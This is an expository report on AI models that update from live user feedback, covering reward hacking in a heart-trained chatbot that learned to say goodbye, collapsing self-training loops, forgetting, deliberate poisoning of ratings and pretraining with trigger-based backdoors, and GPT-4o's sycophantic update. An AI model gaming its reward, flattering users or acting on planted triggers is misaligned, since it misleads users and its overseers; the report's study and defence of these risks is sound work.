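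Meta's study, published the following month, tested training on approval with real users. Han and colleagues first trained a small model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They then used these predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, as rewards for training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Different users got versions trained with no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight on hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

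| Version | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score, offline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate weight | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High weight | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts is real but small in absolute terms. The high-weight version got about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. For the moderate version, the margin of error on the gain runs from roughly 1% to 19%.

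The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't. In some conversations, the version with the high weight said goodbye in reply after reply while the user was still typing.

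Han and colleagues say the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in their own helpfulness score and a fall in safety scores. The predictor was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

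The team recommends using the predictor as a gate to block any release that would lower users' satisfaction, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Much would depend on those other checks, because in the team's own experiment, a gate based only on hearts would have ranked the version that kept saying goodbye above the moderate one.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where some users may be especially dependent on the chatbot. Han and colleagues broke down the results by type of conversation but not by type of user, so their test can't show whether the model had begun to treat susceptible people differently, as a model did in Williams's simulation.

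## What happens to a model over weeks of updates

Most of the experiments so far trained a model once or for a few rounds, but a model on Composer's schedule would go through more than 1,700 updates in a year. Later updates might correct a small error, or the error might compound, because a model that has learned something wrong produces more bad work, which it then learns from.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained a small language model every night on its own work from that day. Across 127 simulated runs, the longest lasting a year, some gains persisted and others disappeared.

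### A shopping assistant that learns overnight

In most runs, the model was a version of Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion weights. It worked as an assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. It received a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, then searched, opened product pages and bought something. Each attempt ended with a purchase or after 15 steps, and the shop scored how well the purchase matched the request.

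Each day the model attempts 30 new requests, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge decides which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night, training adjusts an adapter to make those attempts more likely, and repeats the 150 most recent training examples so that the model doesn't forget them. In the morning the model is tested on 50 requests that it never trains on. The loop has no gate, so the new adapter is used that day whatever the test score.

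The first experiment compared judges over 14 days.

| Who decides which attempts to learn from | Average exam score on day 14 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The shop's own score (the true outcome) | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14 |

Three of the five runs behind the average of 42 reached 54 to 61, and the other two stayed at 14 to 19. This simulated user said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase, so no run had more than seven lessons in two weeks, but every lesson was correct. Even so few lessons could teach the model most of what it needed.

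When the model judged itself, it learned quickly and then got worse. By day 7 it averaged 55 using only its own judgment and 45 when it also used the user's feedback. By day 14 all nine completed runs scored lower than they had on day 7. Kongsilp had too few runs to establish that self-judging ended up better than no learning.

Running for a year didn't help the model that received the user's input and judged itself. Across five runs, its score peaked near 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting value of 15 by day 14, and ended at 5. Three of the five runs ended at 0. In a single year-long run that used the true outcome to judge the model, the score reached 64 by day 14 and ended at 61. A model can therefore go through hundreds of nightly updates without being ruined, but one run is weak evidence that this is typical.

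Kongsilp also checked whether new lessons were overwriting old ones in the adapter. Three alternative designs were meant to protect earlier learning, for example by freezing each adapter after two days and adding a new one. All four designs, including the ordinary adapter, averaged 46 to 53 on day 7 and 26 to 38 on day 14, so the protection didn't stop the decline.

The model learned to press the "Buy Now" button, which is a very simple skill. The exam score is roughly the share of requests that end in a purchase, multiplied by the average quality of a purchase. Two weeks of learning from the true outcome raised it from about 13 (19% × 67) to about 62 (99% × 63), but the model chose products no better than before. The runs that collapsed had mostly stopped buying, which resembles the drop in Composer's editing rate. A subtler skill might take longer to learn, and a few bad lessons might not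 destroy it so quickly.

### When politeness counts as success

Kongsilp next moved the judging from the model to a separate small model, the reader. The reader sees the user's request and reaction but not the assistant's work, and its weights stay fixed during a run, so training the assistant can't change the judge. This worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly. Four of five runs were at 34 to 59 on day 14.

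Kongsilp then made the simulated user behave more like a person, so that some shoppers gave up politely or moved on without a word, and trained a new reader on a wider range of reactions. In the loafers example, the assistant bought nothing, and the shopper said that was perfectly fine, thanked it for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score, with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example.

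Three of the five runs trained on one to three such reactions on the first night. The next morning they scored between 0 and 3 and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14. Nobody in this experiment was trying to harm the model, unlike the hostile users in the next section.

A run with a reader had at most six lessons on its first night, so one mistake could make up most of that night's training. The training also counted each step as a separate example, so a failed 15-step attempt had five times the weight of a three-step purchase. Kongsilp tried counting each attempt once and waiting for five new lessons before training, but two of five runs still collapsed.

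The loop can also make a mistake grow. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the judge accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The share of lessons that are really failures is then

b(1 − s) / [as + b(1 − s)]

As an invented example, suppose the judge accepts half of all successes and 5% of failures. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, about 1% of the lessons it trains on are failures. If it succeeds 15% of the time, 36% are, and at 2% the figure is 83%. The same judge therefore does far more harm to a model that rarely succeeds. A bad lesson that lowers the success rate also makes the next night's lessons worse, while a good lesson that raises it makes them better, so small errors can shrink in one run and compound in another.

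The best evidence for this comes from the first night, when all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 two-week runs with a reader that counted toward this comparison, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one, which never accepted a lesson, ended at 6.

Kongsilp also compared 97 two-week runs and found that those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the run with the larger share always scored lower. Bad lessons explain less of the difference in scores than this figure suggests, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, so a low score also causes bad lessons. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome, and it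 was weak among the self-judging runs alone.

### Clean lessons that faded

Kongsilp's last reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. It doesn't count sarcasm, silence or thanks for the effort as verdicts. On recorded reactions, it classified give-ups and polite complaints as success 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the previous reader. However, it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

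After 14 days, four of its five runs scored 53–60, close to the 63 of the runs with the true outcome. The fifth, which had learned from a single polite give-up on the first night, scored 0. Kongsilp had planned to stop there but extended the runs to 60 days. The scores of the four good runs fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60.

Only 2 to 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. But a clear "yes" was rare, and the model learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome decided which attempts to use. Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell. The shortage of lessons alone may not explain the drop, since runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks, though nobody followed them for longer. Limiting a run with the true outcome to two lessons a day would help settle the question.

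The repeated examples are another possible cause. The 150 most recent examples cover about 40 to 50 lessons. At two lessons a day, the model trains on each lesson for 20 to 25 nights, but at 20 a day, a lesson drops out after two or three nights. Fallah and colleagues also saw training become unstable when old interactions stayed in use for too long, but they used a different training method, so their instability may have had a different cause.

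Such a gradual decline is hard to notice from one day to the next. The four runs lost about a point a day on average, much like the model in the earlier example of repeated approvals. Comparing each new adapter with the best earlier one would have stopped the decline, and even a crude gate would have caught the overnight collapses. Both checks need an exam with known answers, which is easier to provide for a shop than for a general assistant. The developer would also have to delete the bad lesson, or the next night's training would repeat it.

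### When users cannot see the result

Unlike the simulated shopper, who always knew whether the purchase was right, the user in Kongsilp's last experiment often couldn't tell whether the model had done the task correctly. The model handled customer service tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark where an agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans for a simulated customer. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, but the customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation.

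One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it, said that was all, and left. The strict reader scored the conversation 100, with 99% confidence. It had judged the customer's reaction correctly, since the thanks were sincere. Over the experiment, the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that the strict reader accepted as lessons.

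Kongsilp ran two sizes of model for 30 days, with three runs for each combination. The models practised on airline and retail customers but never on telecom customers. The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed on the first and last days.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
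| 1.7 billion weights, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
| 0.6 billion weights, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
| 0.6 billion weights, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

The exams were small, so changes of less than about ten points may be chance, and there were no comparison runs in which the model didn't learn. The clearest result is the larger model's collapse on airline tasks when the reader chose its lessons. In one of those runs, success in daily practice fell from 17% to under 1%, while the agent's turns per conversation rose from about 15 to 22. The smaller model learned from slightly fewer conversations and kept its airline and retail scores.

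Users' reactions don't contain the missing information, so a developer can't solve this problem by studying them more carefully. The same is true when a programmer accepts code before running it. Kongsilp suggests learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and otherwise using later outcomes, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. That evidence takes longer to arrive, which weakens the case for updating every few hours.

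Even the runs with only correct lessons got worse at telecom. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline conversations, where the models succeeded most often. Learning from success may therefore narrow a model towards what it already does well. If users accept an assistant's Python more often than its Fortran, a record of accepted code will be skewed towards Python. Kongsilp treats the possible narrowing as an observation to test, and didn't try balancing the lessons.

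Kongsilp is the sole author of all this work, and Kongsilp's company, Decentralized Science, funded it and owns the code, although the code and data are public. The users were all simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shopper. The strict reader's instructions included an example worded almost identically to the give-up that had fooled its predecessor, so its good results in the shop are not an independent test. The shopping model could also retry a rejected attempt and learn from the comparison in all runs except those with the true outcome, and this difference may explain part of the gap between the judges.

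Larger models may be better judges of their own work, but they can still misread polite users. Qwen3-32B, the much larger model that labelled the reader's training data, classified about half of the polite complaints and half of the sarcastic remarks as approval, even though it had written them itself.

### Forgetting in larger models

Research on larger models suggests that forgetting is less serious. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models of up to 32 billion weights before and after training, across almost 30 combinations of model and method.

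They tracked individual questions because averages can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and training makes it lose ten of those answers and gain ten others. The average is unchanged, but the model has forgotten 10% of the test. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, so Harmon and colleagues subtract

(1 − A) / (k − 1) × (1 − B)

where A and B are the shares of correct answers before and after training, and k is the number of options per question. The first factor estimates how often the model guessed correctly before, and the second how often it was wrong afterwards. With four options, the correction is about 1.3 points, which leaves 8.7 points of real forgetting. A release check based on averages would report no change.

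They found low to moderate forgetting in most cases, usually less in larger models, and often large gains in maths and logic. Forgetting was worst after training on narrow data. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer to an ordinary question inside a Python program, or gave a number when the test required a letter. These models may have retained the relevant knowledge, but they had become worse at following instructions.

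Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study by Luo and others that found the opposite effect of size. Forgetting got worse as models grew, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Most of the new comparisons also used established training methods and carefully prepared data, and none followed a model through hundreds of small updates on what users happened to accept.

Forgetting seems to get worse over longer sequences of training. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), knowledge of the new subjects improved over a series of training tasks while reasoning and reading comprehension declined. In *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025) explain why protection that works at first can fail later. Many methods, like SafeAnchor, steer training away from the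 directions that matter to an old skill. But those directions shift as the model trains, so after enough updates the method is protecting the wrong ones. Their method tracks the shift and keeps updating the protection, which reduced forgetting more than earlier methods did on their benchmarks.

Some of the damage comes from what the new data leaves out. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of models during training to find out where forgetting occurs. When the new data hardly ever contained certain tokens, forgetting was concentrated in the weights that score those tokens as possible next words. In the Fortran example, these tokens could be keywords that never occur in weeks of Python.

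Limiting changes to those weights removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models from 160 million to 12 billion weights. Training was unstable in the eighth. Editing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%. Repair worked better for Llama, whose refusals returned after retraining on ten safety examples, though retraining is a different remedy from editing weights. A developer who discovers this kind of forgetting late may have to go back to an older checkpoint.

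*MSSR* (2026) describes replay, which mixes old examples into the training data, as a particularly practical remedy for forgetting in large models. Replay changes only the data, while other methods have to estimate the importance of billions of weights or add new parts to the model. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes having the model generate the old examples itself, which avoids keeping users' data. This should help most while the model still has the skill in question, because a model that has forgotten Fortran can't generate good Fortran examples.

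Fallah and colleagues report a more hopeful result for learning in sequence. Qwen3-8B had to resist an attacking model in 100 scenarios, which came in five groups of 20. For each of the first four groups, they measured how far the model's final success rate had fallen below its best. The average drop was 4.2 points with their best training method and 8.9 points when the model only read earlier examples. The attacking model adapted as Qwen improved, but the reward came from a program that checked whether Qwen had followed its instructions, much as it came from the true outcome in Kongsilp's shop. They also didn't test whether the model had forgotten anything else.

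### When a model changes the outcomes it learns from

Even recorded outcomes can be misleading training data, because the model's own output may have helped to cause them. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories.

The main example is a hospital program that predicts whether an intensive care patient will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly predicts death, doctors may give the patient only comfort care, and the patient then dies. The hospital records a correct prediction, and the next update makes the program more confident when it predicts death for similar patients. Its score on the recorded outcomes can stay stable or improve while its real accuracy falls.

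Adam and colleagues simulated this with real patient records, training a program on data from 1996 to 1998 and updating it each year until 2019. They assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death comes true, and the program deteriorated. Larger neural networks deteriorated faster when false alarms were common, because they were better at memorising the corrupted records. The researchers tried several ways of finding those records, and none worked well. The most effective remedy was a crude rule that excluded from the next update every patient whose death the program had predicted.

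Smaller, more frequent updates did no measurable extra damage when each update used all the data collected so far, including the clean original records, but they did much more damage when each update used only recent data. Suppose there are 10,000 clean records, each update adds 1,000 new ones, and a tenth of the new ones are wrong. After five updates, 500 of the 15,000 records are wrong, or 3.3%. If the developer trains only on the latest 5,000, 10% of the training records are wrong.

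Kongsilp's loop kept only recent lessons, and Cursor also wants data from the current version of its model. Relying on fresh data creates a conflict for supporters of automatic updating, because it leaves fewer clean old examples to dilute mistakes. Adam and colleagues retrained small classifiers, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is in a product like Composer.

The simulation also gives some support for human correction. It compared two programs that started with about the same number of corrupted records. One had a 20% false alarm rate, but half of its false alarms were corrected at random and never came true. The other had a 10% rate and no correction. The corrected program deteriorated much less. Raising a program's threshold removes only its least confident false alarms, while random correction also removes some confident ones. Overruling an assistant's confident mistakes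 may therefore help more than the number of corrections suggests, provided the corrections reach the training data.

Feedback of this kind doesn't always grow without limit. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) started with 50,000 labelled images and repeatedly added new ones, including images labelled by the model. The researchers tracked how often the model answered "dog", and its bias toward that answer grew less than the maximum their theory predicted. If 30% of the training images are labelled "dog" and the model gives that label to about 30% of new images, adding them keeps the proportion about the same. The bias grew more when the researchers prevented the model's errors in these proportions from shrinking over time. Training on users' approval may not have this stabilising effect, because it makes the best-rewarded answers more common.

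St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has looked for the problem in CHARTwatch, a system it has used since October 2020 to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. The danger is that a correct warning can look wrong, because when staff act on it and the patient recovers, the record shows an alarm with no emergency. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and asked clinicians about them. The clinicians disagreed with 34. The researchers then used what they had observed to simulate repeated retraining.

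Each retraining lowered a standard measure of how well the system distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. Removing patients who had an alert and no emergency from the training data may reduce the damage, but it also excludes the patients whom the system helped most and the alerts that were actually wrong, which the system needs to learn from.

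## Deliberate poisoning by users

Unlike the polite shoppers who ruined some of Kongsilp's runs, some users deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave. The best-known case is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

People often assume that hostile users retrained Tay. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* reported as fact that Tay had learned its racist remarks from others on Twitter. Microsoft had encouraged this idea by promising on Tay's website that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would also record conversations to tailor its replies to each person.

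After the shutdown, Microsoft gave a vaguer explanation. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That doesn't establish that anyone changed Tay's weights. Tay could have tailored its replies with saved notes, and it could repeat a user's words without learning anything. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting people and then produced offensive messages of its own. Those might have come from saved conversations, updated weights or the original training data, so the incident is poor evidence about training. It is still good evidence that a hostile crowd can find a weakness in a public chatbot within hours.

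### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, in August 2022 and planned to improve it with the public's conversations and feedback. Meta required users to be over 18 and to agree not to provoke offensive replies on purpose (Meta AI, 2022). Four days after the launch, Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that the bot had been offensive almost immediately. Users probably hadn't taught it this, because Meta planned to collect conversations first and train on them later.

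Meta's researchers also studied how a model could learn from helpful users without learning from trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. It learned from 200 messages labeled by simulated users, about ten per user. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

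The message filter trains on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest. If its prediction disagrees with the user's label, it removes the message. The user filter removes all messages from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. A combined filter removes the worst users and then the suspicious messages from everyone else. The table shows the final model's error rate on correctly labelled messages.

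| Filter | All users honest | Half flip most labels | Half send only disguised unsafe messages, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering by user helps because trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly. Suppose 20% of an honest user's labels differ from the filter's, compared with 70% of a troll's (invented figures). One mismatch is weak evidence, but if each user labels ten messages, removing anyone with five or more mismatches would catch about 95% of trolls and only 3% of honest users. Used alone, the user filter did worse than the message filter, partly because it also discarded trolls' correct labels.

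The combined filter caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. If 80 of the 200 labels are wrong, it removes about 66 of them along with 57 of the 120 correct ones. This lowers the share of wrong labels from 40% to about 18%, but leaves the model with less than half as many messages to learn from. The model still learned far more from the smaller set.

Every filter in the table made things worse against trolls who sent only disguised unsafe messages and labelled them safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the filters lacked correctly labelled examples of such messages. Without those examples, a filter has nothing from which to learn that the trolls' labels are wrong. A developer could face the same problem if it collects only thumbs-up ratings on a subject that few honest users ask about.

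They also tested the idea on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. A filter that took a user's other messages into account was better at finding the bad ones than one that looked at each message separately. This tested only detection, since they didn't train a chatbot on the filtered conversations. They didn't study repeated updates either, and they warn that trolls behave differently in different places. Microsoft's Xiaoice, a chatbot similar to Tay, was talking to 15 million people in China when Tay launched.

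Meta later used the BlenderBot 3 conversations to train BlenderBot 3x, with methods meant to learn from the helpful users and not from those trying to trick the model (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). Meta estimated that about 30% of participants had held hostile conversations or sent toxic messages, according to the newsletter Import AI (2023). Meta's project page, ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, reports that people preferred the new model and that it gave safer responses in difficult situations. So a model can improve even when nearly a third of its users are hostile, at least if researchers have ten months to work on the data. But most of those hostile users were probably trying to get a rude answer rather than planning an attack on the next version.

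### Planting a false belief with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a planned attack on a developer who trains a model on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Like any customer, the hostile user could choose what to ask and how to rate the reply, but couldn't write the reply or access the training system.

The experiments used small open models with 7 billion weights. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

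| What the hostile ratings promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | from 5% to 51–65% | no lasting effect |
| False financial news | from 34% to about 81% | no lasting effect |
| Code that skips a standard security check | rose to 53% | 60% |

The first column is less alarming than it looks, because a two-choice question shows the model the false answer, and most users don't ask questions that way. When the model answered in its own words, it reverted to what it had learned before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, false statements appeared in 16% of free answers.

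The code result is more worrying for a product like Composer. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than replace a fact it has learned, and a coding model has seen enough insecure code to know how to write it.

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these cases. Hillel and colleagues didn't test the safeguards of commercial services, which may already block such poisoning. The effect also depended on the developer's training method. With another common method, the figures for the invented animal were only 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this effect comparable, but it's much smaller.

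### Why a fixed number matters more than a share

A popular product may get little protection from having more honest users than hostile ones. In the financial news experiment, with 100 hostile examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues think this happens because hostile examples all push the model the same way, while honest feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't push back. A simplified calculation shows the consequence. Let η be the size of each training step, B the number of examples averaged in a step, and m the number of hostile examples. If each one pushes equally hard and honest examples don't push in that direction at all, one pass through the data moves the model by about

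η × m / B

The push from hostile ratings doesn't depend on the number of honest ones. More honest data adds training steps, but those steps don't undo the push. With batches of 100, 200 hostile ratings give a push of 2η whether there are ten thousand honest ratings or a million.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20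 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. An attacker who needs only 250 documents has a much easier job, and it doesn't get harder as developers train on more text.

Souly and colleagues saw the same thing when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, at rates that varied between runs. They didn't show that any of their backdoors would survive a commercial model's full training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that planted behaviour survived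 later training on clean data, and more strongly in larger models, up to 4 billion weights.

The figure of 250 can't be applied directly to a model that learns from feedback. Someone who poisons pretraining writes the text the model learns to imitate, while a user who rates replies can only make the model's own answers more or less likely. The behaviour in the main experiment was also very simple, and Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour or larger models.

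The effect of poisoned data also depends on batch size. A pretraining run takes many thousands of steps, with the poisoned documents scattered among them, while Cursor's Tab loop seems to take about one step per release, averaged over a very large batch. If B grows with the number of users, the effect again depends on the share m/B. In a batch of a million ratings, 200 hostile ones would give a push of only 0.0002η, unless the developer took much larger steps to compensate. Souly and colleagues found some support for this, since attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples over a number of successive steps. A loop that updates every few hours eventually provides those steps.

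Feedback is in one respect easier to poison than pretraining data, because a service that trains on ratings invites every customer to contribute. Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty in pretraining is getting particular documents into the training data.

### Has this happened to a live model?

None of the statements and studies above documents a case of users poisoning a live language model's weights through feedback. Tay comes closest, but Microsoft's explanation doesn't establish that Tay's weights changed. BlenderBot 3 was offensive before Meta had trained it on users' conversations. Hillel and colleagues poisoned models they had set up for the purpose, as did Souly and colleagues.

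The lack of published attacks is weak reassurance. A company might not notice a successful attack, particularly one with a trigger, and might not disclose one it did notice. Attackers have also had few targets, because few products are known to update their weights on live use.

### What each defence costs

The obvious defence is to screen the data before training, and the results of Ju and colleagues suggest screening users as well as single messages. But such a filter also removes feedback that conflicts with the model's current answers, which is the feedback it could learn the most from. A model that still recommended the old date library would flag the programmer whose team had abandoned it. Screening is automatic, so it fits any of the three arrangements. It can fail without anyone noticing, so supporters of human review would want someone to check what it keeps and removes.

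The fixed-count results are a direct reason to cap each user's influence. Suppose 1,000 ordinary users give 4 ratings each, 50 enthusiasts give 100 each, and one hostile account gives 200. A limit of five ratings per account changes the numbers as follows.

| Source | Ratings without a cap | Ratings with a cap of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Enthusiasts | 5,000 | 250 |
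| Hostile account | 200 | 5 |

The attacker now needs 40 accounts to have the same influence, but the developer loses more than half of the honest ratings, including most of those from the heaviest users. A cap also does little against a group of real users who agree with one another. It works badly, too, if it applies to each update separately. At five ratings per update, one account could contribute 200 in just over eight days on Composer's five-hour schedule, but would need more than three years if updates were monthly. A fast loop therefore needs a cap that covers weeks or months, which is easy to write into a plan for automatic updates within approved limits.

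A developer can also hold feedback for a while before using it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the bad data before the defender inspects it. The defender loses most of that advantage if training begins within the hour. A delay gives staff time to notice that fifty new accounts all praised the same odd claim, but it also makes the data stale. After a day, feedback on Composer would come from a version about five releases old, and feedback on Tab from one about 12 to 16 releases old. If Cursor's methods could tolerate data up to 25 updates old, as one of Fallah and colleagues' methods did, a day's delay would do little harm. Of the defences, delay gives a slow update cycle the biggest advantage, because feedback in a slow cycle has to wait anyway.

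Giving each user a separate adapter limits the damage from poisoning, because a hostile user mostly harms her own copy. This strengthens the case for automatic updating, since a bad update affects one person and engineers can delete the adapter. But the developer can no longer pool data from all users, which matters if a model needs many examples of each lesson. Companies would also tend to share an adapter among their staff, so one angry employee could affect the rest.

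Giving each user a separate adapter does not stop a user from deliberately making her own copy misbehave. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving updates on during conversations raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points across four open models.

Comparing a new version with a trusted one can catch poison that got through the filters. The developer keeps a checkpoint trained only on vetted data, gives both versions the same requests and looks at where their answers differ. General tests may miss the poison, as they did with the invented animal, so the requests should include subjects that users have recently been rating. A sudden change in the answers about one company's shares would then stand out. The previous release is a poor choice of trusted version because it may already contain part of the poison. As the vetted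 checkpoint ages, however, more of the differences will be real improvements, which someone has to sort through. The comparison also won't reveal a backdoor unless a request happens to contain the trigger. Developers could use this check as an automatic limit, with a person reviewing only large or strange differences.

Human inspection of random samples becomes much harder if a fixed number of examples is enough. Suppose 250 of a million ratings are hostile. The chance that a reviewer who reads n of them sees at least one is

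1 − (1 − 0.00025)ⁿ

which is 22% for 1,000 ratings. To reach 95%, she would have to read about 12,000, or 100 hours' work at 30 seconds each. With ten million ratings it would take 1,000 hours. She would also have to recognise a hostile rating when she saw one, and a single thumbs up for a plausible headline looks perfectly normal. People are better employed on cases that software has picked out, such as accounts that keep returning to one subject. This still favours human review, but review of selected data more than of random rows.

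### Time to notice and time to repair

Supporters of a slow update cycle argue that it gives people time to notice an attack before release, while supporters of a fast one argue that it lets the developer repair the model quickly. Both arguments depend on how the developer learns of the attack.

Suppose a developer takes ten days to discover a batch of hostile ratings. With a five-hour update cycle, the developer releases a model trained on them almost immediately. With a monthly cycle, ratings wait between 0 and 30 days for the next release, so two thirds of the time the developer discovers the hostile batch before release. If the batch arrives less than ten days before a release, the bad version reaches users. The table gives the average number of days users spend with the bad version, ignoring the few hours a fast repair takes.

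| How the developer finds out | Five-hour cycle | Monthly cycle, with rollback | Monthly cycle, no rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| By inspecting the stored ratings | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| From the model's behaviour after release | 10 | 10 | 30 |

(All the times are invented, and the ten days in the second row start at release.) The slow cycle does better only if someone inspects the ratings during the wait and can restore an earlier version at once. If nobody inspects them until users complain, waiting doesn't help, and without a rollback it makes the repair much slower.

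Rollback is hard when a model is updated frequently. An attack spread over two weeks would affect about 67 Composer releases, and returning to the last release before it would also discard everything the model learned from honest users in that time. Retraining without the hostile ratings requires a record of which account supplied each rating, kept for at least as long as an attack might go unnoticed.

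## Whether human reviewers and automated tests catch bad updates

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. The update had passed automated tests and a trial on live users, and people had decided to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the bad update got through human review.

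### How OpenAI approved a flattering model

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, engineers try many small changes to training separately, combine those that help, and evaluate the combined model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

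Each change had looked good in its own test. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and thumbs data scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. The flattering reply comes out ahead once thumbs data has more than 37.5% of the total weight. If three changes each moved 15 points of weight to signals like this, any one of them would leave the honest reply ahead, but all three would reverse the order. (OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these are invented.)

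OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways. Offline tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Expert staff talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a release, focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test.

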